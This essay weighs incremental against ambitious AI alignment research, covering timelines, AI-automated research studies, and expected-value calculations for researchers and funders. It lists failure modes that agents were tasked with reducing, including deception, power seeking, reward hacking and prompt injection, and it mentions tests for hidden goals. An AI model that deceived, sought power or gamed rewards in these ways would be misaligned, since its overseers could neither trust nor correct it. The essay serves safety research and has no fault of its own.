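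Forethought also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI can do all AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a rushed transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly do this. It thinks money does more good on somewhat longer timelines, because new organisations need time to grow before they can use it well. The estimates depend on debatable judgements, such as how bad it would be if China had more influence. If they are roughly right, a researcher could sensibly work on current models while a funder pays someone else to spend eight years on a theory.

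Some research meant for longer timelines can't wait. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives "nearsightedness" as the main reason to delay research, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But he also gave reasons to start early, including serial depth. If a theory needs five two-year steps, each depending on the one before, it will take ten years however many people join at the end. Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others, and didn't know how far ahead such research has to begin. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on strategy, skills and recruitment, with more direct research after that. That decade ended in 2024, so his schedule is no longer a reason to delay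 direct research.

### What if AI does most of the research?

Another argument for waiting is that most safety research will happen at "crunch time", the period just before AI becomes extremely powerful, when AI systems can do much of the work. If so, what people discover now matters little, and they should concentrate on getting useful research out of those systems safely. The safety researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel questions this in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*. He says the argument implicitly treats research as a sum, in which people do some of the work and AI does the rest. In his multiplicative model, people increasingly supervise AI researchers, and their ability to direct and judge the work limits progress. Better human understanding then makes all of the AI's work more useful.

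The two models lead to very different answers. In this example, AI adds 1,000 researcher-years under one model and multiplies people's existing insight by 100 under the other.

| | People do 10 researcher-years now | People do 20 researcher-years now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI adds 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 |
| AI multiplies by 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the additive case, the first 10 years are about 1% of the total, and 10 more hardly change that total. In the multiplicative case, the same 10 years become 1,000, and 10 more double the total.

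Neither model can be literally true, because the first implies that AI needs no direction and the second implies that AI would achieve nothing without human insight. The multiplier also applies only to insight that is still useful at crunch time. Someone who has spent years learning a tool's quirks may have no useful insight left if the next AI model makes the tool obsolete. Gietelink Oldenziel thinks people should start on very ambitious ideas now, since new AI models are less likely to overtake them.

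One commenter accepted that supervision could be the bottleneck, but expected work on monitoring, control and other ways of overseeing AI to help more than studying a particular problem now in order to supervise AI on it later, as a professor supervises a student. The commenter argued that better oversight would let people safely use more powerful models, which would help with everyone's problems, and that AI would not need expert supervisors for long. Someone replied that nobody can say when a more powerful model is equally safe, because measuring the chance of catastrophe requires the fundamental science that the commenter wanted to postpone.

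The discussion also produced a useful list of what to do before crunch time:

- problems that people must solve before they can safely use AI for research
- problems that AI will not speed up much, such as very conceptual questions and policy
- problems that AI can't speed up yet but could after a few years of human work, such as ARC's theory

The last group doesn't fit neatly into either model. AI might do most of the remaining work once ARC has turned a vague aim into a precise mathematical question, but somebody has to find that question first.

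### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), reports a direct test of how much incremental safety research AI can do. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
| --- | --- |
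| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
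| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal, ignoring what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train the small model for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and weren't allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers. A method was disqualified if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

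For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on three to five tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another has a geometric mean of √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%. Using the geometric mean discouraged the agents from improving on one test while neglecting the others.

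According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Methods developed on the small models worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, it did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals.

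Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the people could not see their results and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen the problem might well have fixed it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 methods each closed exactly half the gap, and the measurements had a standard error of five points, the best would still appear to close about 63%. Researchers at leading companies might also have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

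The difference in cost between agents and human researchers may matter more than which would do better in a fair comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day, though this excludes the cost of the computers that train the small models.

The study also gives some evidence about the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, so the agents apparently didn't need an experienced person to tell them where to begin. But they relied heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without a literature survey, though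 this was a single run. People had also chosen the failures and built the tests.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This result covers only the ten failures and was measured with the same auditing tool whose scores Sonnet had been optimizing, so it does not show that a weaker model can align a stronger one in general. The paper adds an important restriction, "well-characterized", that is missing from the study's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

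### Research questions without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data have changed too much for a certain kind of model that works with tables. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

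The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found a few minor results interesting and recognised some of their own early ideas among the agents' hypotheses. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre", and the other said the agent had drawn a sweeping negative conclusion from a few failed attempts.

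The agents also abandoned their ambitious ideas quickly. They tested the most original hypothesis first, on data too limited to settle it, and moved on when it appeared to fail. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again, although they finished with more than half of their budgets unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly added caveats. This resembles the drift towards easy problems that Wentworth describes, although these agents had no careers or grants to protect.

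Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. An agent running on a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so the result was probably not specific to Opus 4.8 or the software around it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

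Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably has a lot to do with the tasks. Chen and colleagues' agents could try a method, get a score within the hour and try again. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they judged this badly. The set-ups differed in other ways too, so the comparison suggests that the tasks mattered but doesn't isolate their effect.

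### Why some alignment research is hard to hand over

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this difference could be dangerous. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where people can check the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where experts may reasonably disagree. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is also systematically wrong. An AI trained to satisfy human judges on such a task will learn to produce work that looks right to them, and the remaining mistakes will be those people are least likely to notice.

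Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose a company has five tests for hidden goals, and each would miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, all five will miss it only 0.03% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a mistaken assumption that makes them all useless, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 10%. Even if each test result is correct taken on its own, the company could underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of about 300.

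Early in automation, Bowkis and colleagues expect people to keep making most of these judgements, such as whether a result will hold outside the experiment and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. They argue that AI must learn to make such judgements reliably before people hand the research over, because a company that finds its mistake only after releasing a misaligned superintelligence may have no chance to correct it.

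### Which work becomes cheaper first?

The evidence so far suggests that automation will first reduce the effort needed for incremental work that has a clear score. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* similarly predicts, without much confidence, that most research on AI capabilities will become ten times faster before safety research does, because capabilities research gives clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The same reasoning applies within safety research, where it is much easier to tell whether a model has become less sycophantic than whether a theory of deception is right.

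But "measurable" and "incremental" are different categories. Setting up monitoring across a company is incremental, yet much of the work is persuading colleagues to accept delays, which an agent can't do by improving a score. ARC's research is ambitious, but a computer can check whether a new way of estimating a network's output beats sampling. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a famous mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős, though he doubts that current systems can work out which questions are interesting or create new theories. So mathematical safety research could speed up quite early where people have already stated the problem precisely.

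When agents make incremental work cheaper, people add less by doing it. If an agent can improve a detector for $1,000, a person who makes the same improvement saves about $1,000, however much the detector is worth. Companies can also run the agents themselves, which leaves outsiders even less to add. Ambitious work then looks better by comparison, even if it is no more valuable or likely to succeed than before. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, makes the related point that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so time spent on well-specified problems leaves less time for others.

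Automation could also make ambitious projects feasible sooner. Imagine a project that needs 50 researcher-years, 40 for programming and experiments and 10 for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to

40/10 + 10 = 14 researcher-years

Five people could then finish in just under three years instead of ten. They would still need two years for the part that only they could do, however fast the AI became. A supporter of *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full understanding may still come in time, partly because AI could do much of the work and people can prepare for that now. The short-timelines objection is therefore weaker against ambitious projects that are mostly engineering, but it remains strong against those that depend on a long series of new ideas.

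The human part may shrink as well. Chen and colleagues told some agents to pursue only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel. The same judge rated the winning methods on sycophancy and power seeking as more novel than the human ideas, and they scored at least as well as the usual methods on the main tests. In a separate behavioural audit, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These were small variations on a well-defined task, far from a new theory of intelligence, but they are a reason not to assume that original ideas will always come from people.

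If AI becomes able to carry out whole ambitious projects, people who start such projects now may find that they could have waited, though they would at least be better able to judge the AI's results. One reader of Gietelink Oldenziel's post could get useful answers from language models only on subjects they almost understood already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. Researchers who delegate all their routine work may lose some of their ability to judge results. Ord points out that someone who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it, so a newcomer may have good reason to do some incremental research by hand even when an agent could do it for a few dollars.

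## How should a researcher or funder choose?

The understanding that someone gains by doing a task by hand is hard to express as a number, and so is much else that matters in this choice. A rough calculation is still useful because it shows which disagreements would change the decision. It needs four inputs for each project, and readers can put in their own:

- q: the chance that the project succeeds
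- G: how many percentage points success would add to the chance of a good outcome
- t: the chance that the result arrives in time and companies adopt it
- n: the share of the gain that would not have happened anyway

The expected value of the project is

q × G × t × n

To compare projects that differ in cost, divide each value by the cost. If a project could also do harm, subtract the expected harm.

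### The break-even chance of success

G depends on how good the odds already are, and we can calculate it using Shah's S-shaped curve. On that curve, s is the total safety effort that counts, and s = 0 means even odds. Suppose an incremental project is certain to add 0.1 to s, while an equally expensive ambitious project adds 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

If the chance of a good outcome starts at 50%, the incremental project raises it to 52.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. A successful ambitious project raises it to 98.2%, a gain of 48.2 points. The ambitious project is therefore better if its chance of success, q, is more than 2.5 ÷ 48.2, or about 5.2%. If the chance of a good outcome starts at 2%, the incremental project adds 0.21 points and a successful ambitious project adds 50.7, so q only has to be more than about 0.4%.

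The other two inputs move these thresholds a long way.

| | Threshold for q from 50% | Threshold for q from 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | 5.2% | 0.4% |
| 80% of the incremental gain would have happened anyway | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| The ambitious result has a 50% chance of arriving in time | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Both | 2.1% | 0.16% |

The size of the breakthrough matters much more to pessimists than to optimists. Adding 4 to s multiplies the odds of a good outcome by about 55, which is a very large effect for one project. If success adds only 1, the threshold roughly doubles to 10.8% when starting from even odds, but rises about sixteenfold to 6.3% when starting from a 2% chance. In the second case, a modest breakthrough still leaves a good outcome very unlikely, so a pessimist who favours ambitious work has to believe in a very large breakthrough.

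Christiano's estimates for ARC imply that success would have a smaller effect, cutting the risk by roughly a fifth. If the risk starts at 50%, that is a gain of 10 percentage points, and the project would need a 25% chance of success to beat a guaranteed gain of 0.1 in s. But 0.1 is also generous, since hardly any incremental project can be counted on to cut the world's risk by 2.5 points. If the incremental project adds 0.01, the ambitious one needs only a 2.5% chance of success, well below the 10% that Christiano gives ARC.

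People can also agree on the overall chance of a good outcome and still get different thresholds. If two people both put that chance at 70%, the threshold is 7.0% for one who is sure of the value of s that this implies, but 0.7% for one who gets 70% from Shah's exception, in which the world is either almost certainly fine or almost certainly lost.

### Why estimates of q are unreliable

A small error in q can reverse the answer. From even odds, a researcher who thinks q is 3% values the ambitious project at 1.4 points and should choose the incremental one. A colleague who thinks q is 8% values it at 3.9 points and should choose the ambitious one. Past projects can't easily show which of them is right. A run of 20 similar projects would all fail 54% of the time if q is 3% and 19% of the time if q is 8%, and AI safety doesn't have 20 finished projects that resemble any one ambitious proposal.

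Experts struggle to predict results even when the question is much simpler. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing to compare pairs of ideas with the same purpose, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and predict which had scored better in published tests. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Even the best forecaster on each topic, chosen after the results were known, was right only 60% of the time.

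The experts also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. An individual judgement matched the majority of its group 75% of the time, compared with 69% if five people were tossing coins. The experts were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that didn't work, which should worry anyone who funds mathematical safety research.

A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons did better than the experts, judging 29 of the 45 pairs correctly (64.4%) against their 22. With so few pairs, some of the gap may be luck. The system was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which suggests that the experts' sample was unusually hard.

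This evidence bears only indirectly on q. Two published methods with the same purpose may be nearly equally good, so they could be harder to tell apart than a hopeless theory and a promising one. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. But they knew exactly what would count as success, while a grantmaker considering a theory of intelligence does not. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same kind of prediction with 11,488 pairs, calls the outcomes very hard to predict but says researchers form useful intuitions from patterns in earlier work. Ambitious projects tend to have fewer predecessors, so researchers have fewer patterns to draw on.

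Comparing a range of estimates with the threshold is therefore better than arguing over one number. Suppose a researcher thinks q could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. If the threshold is 0.4%, the whole range is above it and the researcher can stop estimating. If the threshold is 5.2%, it falls inside the range, and more thought about q may not help much, so the researcher's skills and what other people are already doing are better guides.

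### Why a funder should spread its bets

A funder can make several grants, so it doesn't have to commit all its money based on one estimate of q. Each approach also becomes less valuable as more people pursue it. The first teams to work on monitoring find the easiest improvements, and a second solution to the same fundamental problem adds little to the first.

Suppose a funder can make ten equal grants, and the odds of a good outcome start out even. The first incremental grant adds 0.1 to s, and each further one adds 80% as much as the one before. Each ambitious grant has an independent chance q of success. The first success adds 4 to s, and any others add nothing. The table shows the resulting chance of a good outcome.

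| Grants | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 incremental | 61.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 5 of each | 60.3% | 64.0% | 69.1% |
| 10 ambitious | 54.6% | 62.7% | 72.2% |

If q is 3%, a funder with a single grant should make it incremental, because q is below the 5.2% threshold. A funder with ten grants does best by making six or seven ambitious, though this is only slightly better than an even split. The even split is also fairly safe if the funder is wrong about q. In this table it is at most about 3 points below the best row, while ten incremental grants could be 11 points below the best row and ten ambitious grants could be more than 6 points below it.

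The balance between incremental and ambitious work matters at the level of the whole field, so a small funder can reasonably spend everything on ambitious projects if others already fund plenty of incremental work, and vice versa. But if every small funder notices the same gap and fills it without telling the others, the field may end up with too much of that kind of work.

### When different projects fail together

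A group of projects is more likely to produce at least one success if the projects don't all depend on the same assumption. Ten projects that each have an independent 5% chance give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose instead that all ten need a decade, and there is a 50% chance that dangerous AI arrives first. If each has an independent 10% chance of success given enough time, its overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 33%.

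Safety methods can also fail together after researchers have developed them, as tests for hidden goals do if they share a mistaken assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that learns to deceive early in training. Human feedback, AI feedback, and the training of strong models by weaker supervisors are all cheap to use, but the same five of these conditions could defeat all three. Bengio's non-agentic AI scientist shares few of their weaknesses, but companies may be unwilling to accept the cost of using it. Debate and the direct editing of a model's internal activity have largely different weaknesses, so they might work well together if researchers can combine them.

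The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgements, and some are shaky. For example, they list one technique as not vulnerable to deception in their summary, but say in the discussion that deception may be a problem for it. Their advice on how to choose is more useful. They think research should often favour methods with different weaknesses over more reliable methods that share the weaknesses of existing ones. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 20% of the time. Adding a method that fails only 10% of the time, but always when the existing one also fails, leaves a 10% chance that both fail. Adding a method that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the existing one, leaves a 6% chance.

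The shortage of qualified evaluators makes this variety harder to achieve. When the same few people judge the proposals, their tastes could lead ten projects that look different to share the same mistake.

### One career is not a portfolio

An individual can't spread a career over ten projects. If nine of a funder's ten ambitious grants fail, the funder may still be pleased, but the nine researchers have each lost years. Someone who cares only about the result for the world could accept this risk, since other people will make the incremental improvements. But most people also have to consider what happens to them if the project fails.

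The value of q depends partly on the researcher. Experienced researchers are more likely to notice early that an idea won't work, and they know more people who can tell them so. Good judgement about which problems to pursue develops slowly because a bad choice may not become apparent for a year, whereas a programming error may show up within minutes. A researcher considering a long project should therefore ask what result would make them stop, and who would notice if they missed it. A time limit on exploration, such as Google DeepMind's, can help if the idea is of a kind that shows promise within that time.

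Savings also affect q, because people who run out of money have to stop. Someone with $240,000 who spends $60,000 a year can work for four years without a salary or grant. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that pay at a frontier company can build up such savings, but that employees often receive their shares gradually, which may tempt them to stay longer than they meant to.

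In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt advises people who take on the hardest problems to balance them with some work that others can easily judge, and to avoid unnecessary sacrifices. People who don't want to give up money or mentorship for such problems should feel free to say so, which tsvibt considers healthier than taking a loosely related job and persuading themselves that it addresses the hard problems.

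Employees need to know whether their employer would let a long project continue. If the company has a 30% chance of cancelling a four-year project each year, the project has a 24% chance of being completed. An idea with a 10% chance of success if completed then has a 2.4% chance overall.

### Should newcomers start with narrow projects?

Most advice to beginners favours small projects. *How to succeed as an early stage researcher* tells them to "go narrow" because they tend to take on too much. It recommends a neat solution to a clearly described puzzle over a list of eleven thoughts about a topic. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* advises its author's younger self to begin with projects of one or two months that senior researchers or the community have approved, and to avoid those of six months or more.

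That researcher keeps to small projects because a group at Google or OpenAI might run similar experiments and make a larger project out of date within weeks. This risk is a good reason to avoid a slow experiment on a popular subject, but a weaker reason to choose a small one, since a small experiment that the large groups would soon have done anyway is mainly useful as training.

tsvibt gives nearly the opposite advice. Beginners should mostly practise on complete proposals for safe and useful AI, by inventing one and then trying to find the fundamental reason it can't work. They should break about five proposals, do something else for a while, then come up with one or two more and break those too. People who study only components won't learn to recognise "shell games", in which each part of a plan looks sound because the difficulty has moved to another part. *How To Get Into Independent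 Research On Alignment/Agency* supplies a broader reason for starting with the whole problem: the field doesn't yet have the right way of thinking about alignment, so finding one is a central part of the job.

Nobody in this disagreement has compared beginners who followed each kind of advice. tsvibt has spent about ten years on the problem and mentored other people, but says that the post was written quickly and that it is unknown whether the mentoring succeeded. Advocates of small projects also draw on experience, but people whose small projects led nowhere are less likely to write guides.

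The two sides partly want to teach different things. A narrow project teaches someone to run an experiment, question the result and finish the work. Looking for the flaw in a whole proposal teaches them what a solution would have to do. Finding that flaw may take only a few days, so a beginner can do both in the same month. Even Braun encourages narrow work, especially by new researchers, as long as they know why they are doing it.

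They disagree more seriously about what should come next. tsvibt thinks ordinary science is too slow to solve alignment, and hopes only that some undiscovered approach might solve it within 50 years. On most forecasts, a solution would then have only a small chance of arriving in time unless people slow AI down, which tsvibt considers more important than this research. Someone who expects no slowdown should use a much lower t in the calculation, even if they accept the rest of the advice.

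### A new researcher

Suppose a recent graduate is choosing between a job improving detectors and a three-year attempt at a theory of how networks generalise. The graduate assumes even odds of a good outcome and thinks companies would have made 80% of the detector improvements anyway, so the threshold for q is 1.0%. These numbers keep the original scale for simplicity. A beginner would contribute far less than 0.1 to s and have a far smaller chance of a breakthrough than an expert, but the comparison stays about the same if both shrink in proportion.

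The graduate is mainly uncertain about their own ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they are suited to theory, and that the project has a 5% chance of success if they are and none if they aren't. Then the project's overall chance of success, q, is 0.5%, and the detector job is better.

But the graduate could first spend three months on a trial. Suppose 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people do well in it. After a good result, the chance that the graduate is suitable rises to 31% and q rises to 1.5%, which makes the theory the better choice. A bad result lowers q to about 0.1%, and the graduate has lost only three months.

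The trial has to resemble the work. Building a slightly better sparse autoencoder would show that the graduate can finish an experiment, but it would reveal little about whether they can invent a theory. A more informative trial would be to find the flaw in an existing theory, propose a repair, and ask an experienced theorist whether it is any good. If nobody suitable has time to answer, a doctorate may be a better next step than working alone, because it funds several years of free research and usually comes with a supervisor.

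### A senior company employee

A senior employee who runs a company's monitoring team has the same theoretical idea as the graduate and much more experience. She also starts from even odds, but she thinks the theory has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. Her decision depends heavily on who would replace her.

*Reasons for and against* observes that many more people want these jobs than companies can hire, so the next candidate may be almost as good. If a replacement would achieve 80% of what she would, the threshold for q is 2.1%. But a senior manager may have influence that a new one would take years to build. If the replacement would achieve only 30% as much, the threshold rises to 7.3%.

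She then has to decide where to pursue the theory. At the company, a larger compute budget might give the finished project a 10% chance of success, but a 30% risk of cancellation each year reduces this to 2.4%. A non-profit with less compute might offer a 6% chance of success and a 70% chance that its funder will renew the grant halfway through, or 4.2% overall. With these numbers, she should leave if she is easy to replace and stay if she isn't.

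Better terms from her employer could change this. She could ask for a fixed amount of compute for several years and find out who could take it away, since even a public promise did not secure Superalignment's share. She should also ask whether she could publish the theory and work on it with outsiders, because companies and teams differ in what they allow. If other companies never see the result, it is less likely to be applied to the system that turns out to be dangerous.

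One reader of *Reasons for and against* gave a further argument for staying, which is that a researcher who turns down a company job and applies for a grant may take money that would have gone to another safety researcher. This matters less for her than it would have a few years ago, because Coefficient Giving wants to increase its spending on ambitious work.

### A grantmaker

A grantmaker also has to include cost. Say an incremental project costs $500,000 and adds 0.02 to s, which is worth 0.5 points when starting from even odds. If companies would have achieved 80% of this anyway, the grant buys 0.1 points, or 0.2 points per million dollars. An ambitious project costs $2 million, would add 4 to s and has a 50% chance of arriving in time. It buys more per dollar than the incremental project if q is above 1.7%. If there is also a 50% chance that another funder would have paid for it, the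 threshold rises to 3.3%.

The grantmaker can now ask reviewers whether the proposal's chance of success is above or below about 2%, which is easier to judge than whether the theory is right. Suppose one reviewer says 8% and three say 0.2%. A majority vote would reject the proposal, but the average estimate is 2.15%, which is enough if no other funder would have paid for it. Expected value depends on the average, so a proposal that one expert rates highly and the rest dismiss may be a better bet than one that they all quite like.

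This works only if the enthusiastic reviewer has reasonable judgement, and Wen and colleagues found that even experts can have little skill at such forecasts. The grantmaker should collect the estimates before the reviewers talk to each other, and ask each reviewer to predict a result the project will produce within a year, such as whether the method will work on a slightly larger network. After a few dozen grants, the accuracy of these predictions will give the grantmaker some idea of whose estimates deserve more weight, long before anyone knows which ambitious projects succeeded.
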